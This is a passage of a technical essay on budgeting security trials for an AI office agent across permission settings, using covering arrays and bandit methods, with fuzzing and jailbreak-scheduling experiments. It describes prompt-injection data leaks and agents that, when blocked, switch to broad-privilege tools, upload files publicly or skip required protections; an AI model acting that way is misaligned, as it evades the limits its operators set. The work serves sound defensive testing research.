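| 8 | Allowed | Ask first | Off | Allowed |
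| 9 | Allowed | Allowed | Ask first | Ask first |

Any two columns of the array contain all nine combinations of settings exactly once. Each setting of each permission appears in three rows, so with 90 trials per row the tester can compare 270 trials with email off to 270 with email allowed. Changing one permission at a time would provide only 90 trials for each of those settings. At a failure rate of about 30%, the standard error of the difference would be 3.9 percentage points with the array and 6.8 with one-at-a-time testing. This advantage holds only if the effects of the permissions are additive. Otherwise, the comparison for email also includes the joint effects of the other permissions.

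#### A danger that needs three permissions

A serious leak can require private data, content written by an attacker and a way to send data out. In the office example, suppose the agent finds private data in its files, reads the attacker's instructions on a web page and can send data out only by email. Suppose also that a sandbox stops the shell from doing any of these things. The leak can then happen without anyone's approval only if files, network and email are all set to "allowed".

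The array includes every pair of these settings but never all three together. In configuration 7, the agent can read the files and the web page but has no email. In configuration 8, it has files and email but no network, and in configuration 3, it has network and email but no files. A tester could run all 810 trials on this array without seeing the leak.

Any three permissions have 27 combinations of settings, and nine rows can contain at most nine of them. If the tester assigns the settings at random when building the array, any given combination has a two-in-three chance of being missing.

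A tester who knows about the dangerous combination can include it without adding a test. Swapping "off" and "allowed" throughout the email column turns configuration 7 into that combination, and the array still contains every pair. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such swaps preserve coverage for on-off settings, and the same reasoning works for three settings. But this only helps with dangers the tester has already thought of.

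The four possible groups of three permissions have 27 combinations of settings each, or 108 in total. An array that covers all 108 needs 27 configurations. The table compares this array with the other plans for 810 trials.

| Plan | Configurations | Trials for each | Pairs of settings covered | Combinations of three covered |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| One permission at a time, starting from "off" | 9 | 90 | 30 of 54 | 28 of 108 |
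| Array for pairs | 9 | 90 | 54 of 54 | 36 of 108 |
| Array for combinations of three | 27 | 30 | 54 of 54 | 108 of 108 |
| Equal allocation | 81 | 10 | 54 of 54 | 108 of 108 |

Covering arrays reduce the number of configurations to test, but not the number of trials needed to detect an intermittent failure. In the nine-row array, each pair of settings appears in one configuration and gets 90 trials. If the trials are instead split equally across all 81 configurations, each pair appears in nine configurations with ten trials each, which also makes 90. The office tester has enough trials to cover all 81 configurations, so the array has little advantage for finding failures unless each configuration takes a lot of work to set up.

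#### When there are too many configurations

Covering arrays become much more useful when the configurations outnumber the trials. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six configurations contain every pair. Serra and colleagues give the general rule: *N* configurations are enough for *k* on-off settings if

$$k \le \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}.$$

Baltes and Treude counted 185 settings in Claude Code's documentation. By this formula, 11 configurations would cover every pair of values for that many on-off settings. Most combinations of three or more values would remain untested.

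Real products forbid some combinations. For example, an email tool might not work with the network off, which would make configuration 8 impossible. Finding the smallest array then becomes NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Small cases can still be easy. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with four settings and one forbidden combination, where nine of the 34 valid configurations cover every valid pair.

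For larger systems, testers use programs that build arrays quickly but not perfectly. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two common ones, PICT and Jenny, on 100 randomly generated systems with five to 30 settings. The last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. A tester could therefore skip those tests by stopping at 90% coverage, but should first check that the missing pairs do not include dangerous ones, such as access to private files combined with unrestricted email.

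#### How many settings does a failure need?

Testing pairs makes sense only if most failures depend on one or two settings. The classic evidence that they do comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which compared 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws in 109 recalled medical devices for which there was enough information. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

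According to Qin and colleagues, the wider research by Kuhn's group shows that testing pairs of settings could detect over 70% of faults, and testing combinations of three could detect about 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. For the office agent, covering all combinations of four settings would mean testing all 81 configurations.

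These studies predate AI agents by about two decades. The usual reasoning is that a test containing the faulty combination will reveal the fault, but an agent may fail in only one of a hundred trials with the same settings. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. An agent chooses the order of its own actions, and one misleading web page early in a task can affect everything that follows.

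*TestifAI* (2026) describes earlier work on other kinds of AI that used covering arrays to choose which combinations of image distortions or other input changes to test. Those methods aimed to make test sets varied and complete, and did not predict how the changes would interact. Separate evidence is needed on how many permission settings an agent failure usually involves.

### Testing only the most permissive configuration

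The cheapest plan of all is to put every trial on the configuration with everything allowed. The argument for it is that an agent with more permissions can do everything that a more restricted agent can, so the open configuration should reveal every problem. The first part of this is correct. If *A*(*C*) is the set of actions available under configuration *C*, and *C*′ is the same configuration with a permission removed, then

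$$A(C') \subseteq A(C).$$

Shi and colleagues prove this for the permissions in their system, and it holds generally as long as removing a permission doesn't switch on something else.

A restricted configuration can have a higher failure rate than an open one, because the rate also depends on which of the available actions the agent chooses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a colleague. If email is allowed, the agent sends an email. If email is off but the network is allowed, it may upload the report to a public file-sharing site and post the link. The agent could have done the same under the open configuration but had no reason to, so a tester who ran only that configuration might never see the problem.

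Agents change course when something blocks them. Davidovich and colleagues found that some models retried the blocked action, some looked for another way and some gave up. All 12 models completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. The experiment did not measure security violations, so it does not show that restrictions make agents more dangerous.

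The experiments in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* are closer to the security question. Yang and colleagues gave agents six tools for each of 544 tasks, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the narrow tools failed with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five cases, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents skipped a required protection more often when the tool providing it had failed (41 of 249 runs) than after randomly placed faults (9 of 247).

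In both experiments, the obstacle was a broken tool rather than a permission set to "off", and an agent may respond differently to a clear refusal. The results still make it unsafe to assume that the open configuration has the highest failure rate. Hagag and colleagues' browser experiments give another reason for doubt, because a team of specialists with narrow permissions completed more harmful tasks than one agent with broad permissions.

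The open configuration deserves some extra trials because every harmful action is possible there. Running all 810 trials on it would give a 56% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a thousand trials, compared with 1% for the ten trials it receives under equal allocation. But 810 trials without a failure would not show that the other 80 configurations are safe. If a failure appeared, the tester would still need to test configurations with fewer permissions to learn which permission to remove.

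## How do adaptive methods decide which configuration to test next?

An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next trial. A tester who always chooses the configuration with the highest observed failure rate can get stuck on a safer one. Suppose two configurations have true failure rates of 20% and 60%, and the tester runs one trial of each. The safer one happens to fail and the more dangerous one happens to pass, so their observed failure rates are 100% and zero. The tester then keeps testing the safer configuration. Its observed rate drifts down towards 20% but stays above zero, so the more dangerous configuration never gets a second trial.

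To avoid this, the tester has to use some trials for exploration (trying configurations with few results) and the rest for exploitation (returning to those that have failed often). Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and that the problem is named for a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts. For a security tester, the payout is a failure by the agent. The rules below are meant to produce as many failures as possible, and a tester who wants accurate estimates or a reliable ranking needs different rules.

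### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest bandit method, epsilon-greedy, sets aside a fixed share *ε* of the trials for random choices. If configuration *i* has failed *f<sub>i</sub>* times in *n<sub>i</sub>* trials, the rule is

$$\text{next} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i \; f_i/n_i & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon, \\ \text{any configuration, at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

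After each trial, the tester updates the counts and applies the rule again. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used this rule with *ε* = 0.1 to divide trials among 70 test scenarios for an airline customer-service agent. The study did not vary the agent's permissions.

With the same setting, the office tester would pick a configuration at random in about 81 of the 810 trials, an average of one per configuration. By chance, about 30 of the 81 configurations would get no random trial. The other 729 or so trials would go to whichever configuration had the highest observed rate at the time.

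Maji and Ghose Chowdhury ensure that every configuration gets at least one trial by assuming that untested ones have a failure rate of 100%. But a configuration with a true failure rate of 30% has a 70% chance of passing its first trial, which leaves it with an observed rate of zero. After that, it is tested again only when the method selects it at random, which happens about 0.9 times on average. Overall, the tester has about a 47% chance of ever seeing it fail, compared with 97% under equal allocation.

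Epsilon-greedy also allocates its random trials poorly. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000 and a third in two of five. The second option is almost certainly not the best and the third might be, but epsilon-greedy gives both the same share of random trials.

### Upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, gives little-tested configurations a bonus that shrinks as results come in. After *t* trials in total, the tester calculates a score for each configuration and tests the one with the highest score:

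$$U_i = \frac{f_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

The constant *c* controls how much the method explores. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) sets it to √2 and uses UCB to choose among ten styles of attack prompt, such as role play and slang. With that value, after 100 trials in total, a configuration with four failures in ten trials scores 1.36 and one with no failures in two trials scores 2.15, so the tester would choose the second one next.

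These scores are far above 1, the highest possible failure rate, which is a problem when the budget is small. By the end of the office tester's 810 trials, a configuration with ten trials would still have a bonus of 1.16, larger than any possible difference between two failure rates. If one configuration failed half the time and the other 80 failed one time in ten, the allocation would be close to equal, with roughly 23 trials for the worst configuration and just under ten for each of the others. A smaller *c* would concentrate the trials sooner, but with a greater risk of giving up on a dangerous configuration because it happened to fail rarely in its first few trials.

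### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for dividing patients in a clinical trial between two treatments. For each configuration, it uses a probability distribution over possible failure rates instead of a bonus.

The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and it narrows as the two numbers grow. Beta(1,1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, call it the natural starting point. The method then works as follows:

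1. Give every configuration the distribution Beta(1,1), called the prior because it comes before any results.
2. Draw one random failure rate from each configuration's distribution.
3. Run a trial of the configuration with the highest draw.
4. Add one to that configuration's *α* if the trial was a failure, or to its *β* if it was not. Return to step 2.

After *f<sub>i</sub>* failures in *n<sub>i</sub>* trials, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

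$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(1 + f_i,\; 1 + n_i - f_i).$$

A configuration with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets tested. In the three-option example from Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling picks the option with 600 successes 82% of the time, the option with only five trials 18% of the time, and the option with 400 successes almost never. These percentages are the probabilities that each option is the best, given the results so far.

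#### The cost of a poor starting guess

The Beta(1,1) prior has a mean of 50%, which is much too high if most configurations rarely fail. Suppose one office configuration has a well-established failure rate of 30%, and each of the other 80 has passed ten trials in a row. Most of those 80 will produce low draws, but the highest will be above 35% half the time. Even after more than 800 trials, Thompson sampling would therefore usually pick one of the 80 over the configuration that fails 30% of the time, so with this prior it would behave much like equal allocation. It would focus on the weakest configuration much sooner if that configuration failed 90% of the time, because two clean trials of each of the others would usually be enough to keep their draws lower.

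A tester who expects failure rates of around 5%, perhaps based on earlier versions of the agent, can start from Beta(1,19), which has that mean. The highest draw from 80 untested configurations would then be around 22%, so the configuration with the 30% rate would win most rounds from the start. Russo and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with three options that rarely succeed, where a uniform prior led to slower learning and worse choices than priors that matched the true distributions.

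The Beta distribution also keeps UCB's bounds between 0 and 1, the range of possible failure rates. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes a version called Bayes-UCB, which scores each option by a high quantile of its posterior, such as the 95th percentile. For configurations with four, one and no failures in ten trials, the 95th percentiles are 0.65, 0.36 and 0.24.

### Adding severity

The methods above count a leaked calendar entry and a deleted database as one failure each. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury instead try to maximise the total severity of the failures that the tester sees:

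$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{B} s_{A_t} F_{A_t,t}\right].$$

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the option chosen for trial *t*, *s* is its severity score, and *F* is 1 if the trial fails and 0 otherwise. The scores were fixed before testing. A scenario scored 5 if the task included an irreversible action, 4 if it changed data and involved a payment or a confirmation, 3 if it only changed data, and 1 if it only looked something up.

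To account for severity in Thompson sampling, the tester multiplies each configuration's random draw by its severity score and tests the configuration with the highest product. Suppose three office configurations have had ten trials each. A failure in configuration A would clutter a shared folder, one in B would send a confidential email to the wrong colleague, and one in C would delete a database.

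| | A | B | C |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Failures in ten trials | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior | Beta(5,7) | Beta(2,10) | Beta(1,11) |
| Mean failure rate | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Chance of getting the next trial, ignoring severity | 91% | 7% | 1% |
| Severity score | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean × severity | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Chance of getting the next trial, with severity | 29% | 42% | 29% |

Accounting for severity puts B first and C level with A. C ranks this high despite never having failed because its posterior still allows for a failure rate above zero.

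Epsilon-greedy gives a different order for the same results. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also tested a version that multiplies the observed failure rate by severity, which here gives 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and zero for C. Because C's observed failure rate is zero, its score stays at zero however severe a failure would be, and C would get a trial only by random choice. The method can therefore neglect configurations where harm is rare but severe.

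The results also depend heavily on the severity scores. If the tester gave C a severity of 10 instead of 5, C's mean product would double to 0.83, well ahead of B's. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong or incomplete severity score could make the method systematically neglect serious scenarios.

### Learning from configurations that share permissions

The methods so far treat every configuration separately. If an agent often leaks data when it has file, network and email access, that result doesn't change the estimate for the same configuration with shell access added, although the agent is likely to behave similarly in both.

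Russo and colleagues illustrate the value of shared evidence with a commuter who wants to find the fastest way to work. Their simulated road network has 184,756 routes, far too many to try. But the routes share roads, so a commuter who learns how long each road takes also learns about routes that nobody has driven. Permission configurations similarly share settings. The tester's problem is harder because the tester sees only whether the whole trial failed, while the commuter can time each road.

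A regression can estimate how much each setting contributes. The tester describes configuration *i* by features *x<sub>ij</sub>*, each equal to 1 if the configuration has setting *j* and 0 if it does not. A logistic regression then predicts the failure rate as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_{ij})}},$$

with weights *w* chosen to fit all the results so far. For the office agent, "off" can be the baseline for each permission, with one feature for "ask first" and another for "allowed". The model then has nine weights to estimate in place of 81 separate failure rates.

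Maji and Ghose Chowdhury feed such a prediction into Thompson sampling. They use 17 features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, and refit the regression after every trial. The prediction enters the Beta distribution as pseudo-counts, which act like the results of imaginary trials:

$$\alpha_i = 1 + \lambda \hat p_i + f_i, \qquad \beta_i = 1 + \lambda(1 - \hat p_i) + n_i - f_i.$$

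The constant *λ* is the number of imaginary trials, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set it to 2. If the regression predicts a 60% failure rate for a configuration with no trials, its distribution is Beta(2.2, 1.8), with a mean of 55%. A prediction of 5% gives Beta(1.1, 2.9), with a mean of 27.5%. Both have a reasonable chance of being tested, but the one with the higher prediction will usually go first. Once each has had ten real trials, the two imaginary ones matter much less.

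#### When the shared model is wrong

The method tends to correct a prediction that is too high, because it runs more trials of that configuration and the results lower the estimate. The speed of the correction depends on *λ*. Suppose the regression still predicts a 60% failure rate for a configuration that has passed ten trials in a row. With *λ* = 2, the mean of the configuration's distribution is about 16%. With *λ* = 32, it is still 46%, so the tester will keep wasting trials on that configuration.

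A prediction that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the configuration then gets fewer trials and the error is less likely to be corrected. With a prediction of 5%, an untested configuration starts with a mean of about 8% if *λ* = 32, compared with 27.5% if *λ* = 2. A large *λ* can therefore keep a configuration from ever being tested properly. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tried values of 2, 8, 16 and 32 and found that the choice mattered only at their smallest budget, 50 trials. Their features may have predicted failures reasonably well, so the result does not show that the choice would matter as little with a bad model.

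When predictions are too low, combinations of permissions are a likely cause. For example, if the tester has so far allowed at most two of files, network and email, no trial has shown the leak that needs all three, so the regression has no data from which to predict it when all three are allowed.

The tester can add features for combinations of settings, but with each addition, a result from one configuration says less about the others. Including every pair of settings raises the number of weights from nine to 33, and including combinations of three raises it to 65. With combinations of all four, the model has 81 weights, one for each configuration, so a result from one configuration need no longer affect the prediction for another. A precaution that adds fewer weights is to include features only for combinations that the tester already suspects, and to keep *λ* small.

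### Dropping a configuration or testing it less

Some methods eliminate configurations as testing proceeds. Successive halving divides the budget into rounds. In each round, it tests every remaining configuration equally, then drops the half that scored worst. For a security tester, these would be the configurations with the lowest observed failure rates.

Going from 81 configurations to one takes seven rounds of about 115 trials. In the first round, each configuration gets only one or two trials, so one that fails 30% of the time has about a 61% chance of passing them all. If fewer than half of the configurations fail in that round, the tester has to choose arbitrarily which of the configurations with no failures to drop. Later rounds give each remaining configuration more trials, reaching 58 for each of the last two, but they cannot bring back a configuration that the tester has already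 dropped.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* compares successive halving with a method that keeps weaker candidates at lower priority. The experiment divided money among 34 runs of coding agents, and the goal was to choose a good, affordable agent. The alternative method first tries to buy two results for each candidate, then ranks them on accuracy and cost. Its priority for candidate *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{n_i + 1}},$$

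where *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a small group of leaders and 0.15 for everyone else. Successive halving reached the target for selection quality after spending $353.62, and the alternative after $379.19. Buying every result would have cost $5,399.89. The gap between the two methods is small enough to be chance. Halving was also cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks when the simulated tester knew the cost of each result in advance, but on only four without that knowledge.

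That experiment suits a buyer better than a security tester. A buyer loses little by dropping the best agent if the second-best is nearly as good, but a tester who drops the only configuration that can leak customer data may never find the leak. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* notes that even in the buyer's setting, a tight budget can mean that some candidates are eliminated before there are any results for them.

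Reducing a configuration's share of trials can also amount to dropping it. With 81 configurations, the rule has nine leaders. A configuration outside that group with two trials has a priority of 0.087, and it would not get a third trial until each leader had about 132. That would take more than 1,300 trials in total, so the office tester would run out of budget before testing that configuration again, unless it joined the leaders. Before relying on such a rule, a tester should work out how many trials the lowest-priority configurations will receive.

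dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, discusses the same choice for a tool that attacks websites to find their weaknesses. The tool chooses among specialised attack routines, and a small, fast model estimates the probability that each is relevant to the target. It drops routines that score below a threshold but always keeps at least a third. As an alternative, dos Santos proposes using the model's estimate as a prior for Thompson sampling, so that unlikely routines keep a small chance of running. The paper recommends dropping routines when time is short and keeping them on a smaller budget when the aim is discovery. It does not test the alternative, but the advice fits security testing, where the aim is usually to find problems that nobody has predicted.

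### Parallel trials and changing agents

An adaptive method has to wait for results before choosing the next test, and running all 810 trials one by one would take about 42 hours. Running them in batches of 27 is a compromise that takes 30 rounds, or about an hour and a half.

Thompson sampling works well with batches because each trial gets its own random draws, so the batch covers several configurations. The basic UCB rule would choose the same configuration 27 times, since its scores don't change until new results arrive. The tester can avoid this by counting trials still in progress when calculating the bonus.

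Adaptive methods also need a way to forget, because an update to the agent can make old results misleading. Russo and colleagues describe a simple version in which every configuration's parameters move a fraction *γ* of the way back towards their starting values before each new result comes in:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\alpha_i + \gamma \alpha_0, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\beta_i + \gamma \beta_0.$$

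With *γ* = 0.01, evidence about a configuration loses about 63% of its weight over 100 trials of other configurations. The configuration's distribution widens again, so the method eventually retests it. If an agent changes only when its developer releases an update, applying a larger *γ* once per release makes more sense than applying a small one after every trial.

### Precedents in fuzzing

Security researchers used bandit methods to divide test budgets long before they tested AI agents. In fuzzing, a program makes many slightly altered copies of a starting input, or seed, and feeds them to other software to see whether it crashes. The program has to decide how many copies of each seed to try. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury trace the use of bandit methods for this choice to work by Woo and colleagues in 2013.

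A later tool changed what counts as a payout. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *EcoFuzz*, found that AFL, a popular fuzzer, wasted much of its effort on seeds that kept sending the software down the same few paths through its code. EcoFuzz counts a success only if an altered input reaches a new path. If *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that a copy of seed *i* follows path *j*, and the fuzzer has already found *n* paths, the chance of success is

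$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}.$$

This chance falls as the fuzzer finds more paths, whereas in the standard bandit problem each option's success rate stays the same. The number of options also grows, because every input that reaches a new path becomes a new seed. EcoFuzz tests untried seeds until none remain, then returns to the seeds most likely to reach a new path. In tests on 14 programs, it covered 214% as many paths as AFL with 32% fewer test inputs.

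Yue and colleagues chose new paths over crashes partly because, as Woo and colleagues had pointed out, a fuzzer that concentrates on one seed may trigger the same crash repeatedly. Agent testers face the same problem. Suppose that under one configuration an agent leaks a password in 40% of trials and does something else harmful, which the tester hasn't yet seen, in 2%. Further leaks add little once the tester knows about the first, but a method that counts every failure will keep returning to this configuration. A method that counts only new kinds of failure would score it at 2% and probably move on. The tester would have to decide in advance when two failures are of the same kind, for example when the agent misuses the same tool on the same type of data.

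Researchers have since applied most of the ideas above to fuzzing. *Greybox fuzzing as a contextual bandits problem* (2018) uses part of an input's content to decide how much effort to spend on it, much as a regression on permissions would. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) uses Thompson sampling to schedule seeds, and *BandFuzz* (2025) divides computing resources among several fuzzers. Fuzzers can explore far more than agent testers can, though. Yue and colleagues used 490 days of processor time to evaluate EcoFuzz, and a fuzzer can run a huge number of inputs in that time. Agent trials are much slower and more expensive, so an agent tester has to choose exploratory trials more carefully.

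## How much have adaptive methods gained in experiments?

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury ran the fullest test of adaptive allocation on an AI agent. With a budget of 50 trials, their best method found 3.5 times as much severity-weighted failure as equal allocation did. But they divided the trials among test scenarios and never changed the agent's permissions. Related experiments divided their budgets among attacks, prompts or pieces of software, with gains ranging from none to about fivefold.

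### Seventy airline scenarios

The agent was GPT-4o working as an airline's customer-service assistant, and a second GPT-4o played the customer. Fifty of the 70 scenarios came from τ-bench, a public test of such agents, and the researchers added the other 20. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the booking system did not match the correct ones. There was no attacker, so the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as changing a booking wrongly.

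The researchers recorded 824 trials, six to 17 per scenario, and replayed them for each method. Each time a method chose a scenario, it received one of that scenario's recorded results, without repeats. They repeated this with 30 shuffles of the results, using the same 30 for every method. They then compared each method with an oracle, an imaginary tester who knows every result in advance and picks the most severe failures. The table shows the share of the oracle's severity-weighted total that each method found.

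| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random choice | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Epsilon-greedy on failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Epsilon-greedy on severity × failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with severity | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
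| The same, with scenario features (contextual) | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling performed best, but the simple rule of multiplying severity by the observed failure rate did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require random draws or a regression. The simple rule was slightly ahead at 100 trials, both versions of Thompson sampling were clearly ahead at 300, and all four adaptive methods performed about equally at 700.

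The published cost figures imply that, over 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling found about twice as many failures as equal allocation (44 versus 22), and that these were about 1.7 times as severe on average (4.9 versus 2.9). Epsilon-greedy based on failure rate alone found about 42 failures, so returning to scenarios that had already failed accounts for nearly all of the increase in number.

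Those 42 failures had an average severity of about 4.0, although the rule ignores severity. This suggests that the scenarios that failed most often also tended to be severe, which makes the task much easier than if severe failures were rare. Failures were also common overall, occurring in about 43% of trials under equal allocation, so the adaptive methods had plenty of feedback from the start.

#### What the scenario features added

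The features helped only while the tester had few results. They raised the severity-weighted total by about 5% at 50 trials and 3% at 100, and made no detectable difference after that. By then, each scenario's own results were more informative than a prediction from similar scenarios. Removing the four features that determine the severity score did not measurably change the results, so the benefit did not come from counting severity twice.

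At 300 trials, contextual Thompson sampling beat the epsilon-greedy severity × failure rate rule by about 9%, and Thompson sampling without features did equally well. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute this lead to exploration. The epsilon-greedy rule keeps exploring at the same rate, while Thompson sampling explores less as results accumulate. The epsilon-greedy rule also tends to neglect scenarios that pass their first trial, which probably contributed to the gap.

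The differences in these comparisons are statistically significant, with *p*-values far below 0.001 at 300 trials. But all 30 replicates shuffle the same 824 results, so the tests only rule out the order of the results as an explanation. Whether the same method would do best with another agent or another set of scenarios can't be determined from these tests.

#### Trials spent on scenarios that never failed

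Of the 70 scenarios, 24 had no failures in the recorded trials. Equal allocation used 34.2% of its 50 trials on them, compared with 5.5% for the simple severity rule and 2.8% for contextual Thompson sampling. A scenario with no failures in six to 17 trials may still have a failure rate of several percent, so some of the trials used on these scenarios were useful checks.

By 700 trials, contextual Thompson sampling was spending 23.4% of its budget on these scenarios because it had used up most of the recorded results for the others, which is also why its lead over equal allocation shrank to 1.2 times. In live testing, results never run out, so a method that counted every failure could keep running the worst scenario, and its lead on this measure would not shrink. The smaller lead at 700 trials therefore doesn't show that the office tester has little to gain, even though 700 trials for 70 scenarios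 and the office tester's 810 trials for 81 configurations both come to ten each.

#### The same failure, counted again

A lead of that kind may be worth little, because the measure counts a repeated failure in full every time. With 50 trials, equal allocation ran 50 scenarios once each, so its 22 or so failures each came from a different scenario, covering almost half of the 46 scenarios that ever failed. Nearly all of the 44 failures from contextual Thompson sampling had a severity of 5. The oracle's totals imply that the recordings contain only 70 to 85 failures of that severity, and because there are about 12 recorded trials per scenario, these probably came from 10 to 15 scenarios. A tester who wanted to list everything that can go wrong would probably have learned more from equal allocation.

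Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not mean finding more kinds of failure. They also used the same severity scores to guide the methods and to grade them, so the experiment cannot show how much wrong scores would worsen the results. They claim to find five times as much failure per dollar, but that figure includes only the fees for simulating the customer, which were under ten cents for 50 trials, and not the cost of running the agent.

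### When each target counts only once

Fuzzing results show how much the counting rule matters. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (Liu and Tong, 2026) divided a budget among smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Each contract counted once, when the fuzzer first reported the right type of flaw. With an average of 100 test runs per contract, equal allocation found flaws in an average of 53.2 of 143 contracts. A planner with perfect foresight would have found flaws in 73.8, so there was plenty of room to improve on equal allocation.

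All eight adaptive methods that learned during the test did worse overall than equal allocation, the best of them by 1.7%. They relied on signals such as how much new code a contract's tests were reaching, but these signals were no better than chance at predicting when a flaw was about to be found. One method covered 14.4% more code, as intended, but this did not reveal flaws in more contracts.

Liu and Tong did better with a plan made beforehand. They trained a model on earlier runs to predict how many tests each contract would need, and the resulting plan beat equal allocation by about 5% in new runs of the same contracts. An agent tester gets better feedback than these fuzzers did, because each trial shows directly whether the agent failed. But if each configuration counts only once, the tester gains nothing by testing it again after its first failure. The tester must then choose among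 configurations that have passed every trial so far, and a few passes are weak evidence of which will fail next.

Adaptive methods can still find more distinct problems in some settings. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey, describes a bandit method for choosing among fuzzing configurations. The method found 1.5 times as many unique bugs as an existing tool in the same time. Its designers also changed how long each configuration ran, so the choice of configuration may explain only part of the gain.

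### Choosing among attacks

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, face a similar choice when they have more attacks than they can run. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allowed five attempts per harmful request, chosen from a fixed library of 30 attacks, and stopped at the first success. The targets were chat models without tools. One method always used the attacks in order of past success rate. Thompson sampling started from the same rates, gave them the weight of five imaginary trials, and updated them after each request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded against GPT-5.2.

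| Situation | Fixed order | Thompson sampling |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Past success rates, no added defence | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| Past rates, defence that reconstructs the request's intent | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Past rates, defence that checks for consistent answers | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Past rates, defence with a separate detector model | 19.0% | 25.4% |
| No past rates, no added defence | 19.0% (random order) | 64.0% |

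With good past results and an unchanged target, learning during the test added almost nothing. On Gemma-4-26B, a weaker target, it lowered the share of successful requests from 90% to 87%, because the random draws sometimes put a worse attack ahead of a better one. Learning helped more with the detector, which changed the target so much that the attack with the best record fell out of the top ten. It helped most when there were no past results.

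Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Thompson sampling's success rate varied by two to eight percentage points with the order of the requests, so its 3.8-point lead against the consistency check is not convincing. Adding a language model that read descriptions of the attacks and ranked them for each request helped more. Combined with online feedback, this ranking raised the success rate against the detector to 34.6%.

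#### Four planners and seven strategies

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared equal allocation with epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling for dividing conversations among seven attack strategies. Each method started with the results of 200 conversations split equally among the strategies and then allocated 200 more.

The gain depended on how much the strategies differed. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, equal allocation succeeded in 29.0% of the second 200 conversations, epsilon-greedy in 57.0%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%. Thompson sampling's rate was therefore 2.4 times that of equal allocation. If the first 200 conversations also succeeded about 29% of the time, its rate over all 400 was about 50%, or 1.7 times that of equal allocation. Against Amazon Nova Pro, equal allocation already succeeded 80.0% of the time, and the adaptive planners reached 85.0%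 to 87.5%.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, the published success rates are 78% for equal allocation and 84% or 85% for the adaptive planners. But the successes listed for the seven strategies under equal allocation add up to 164 out of 200, or 82%, so the true gain may be only two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gain could not have been large, because even the best strategy succeeded only 93% of the time.

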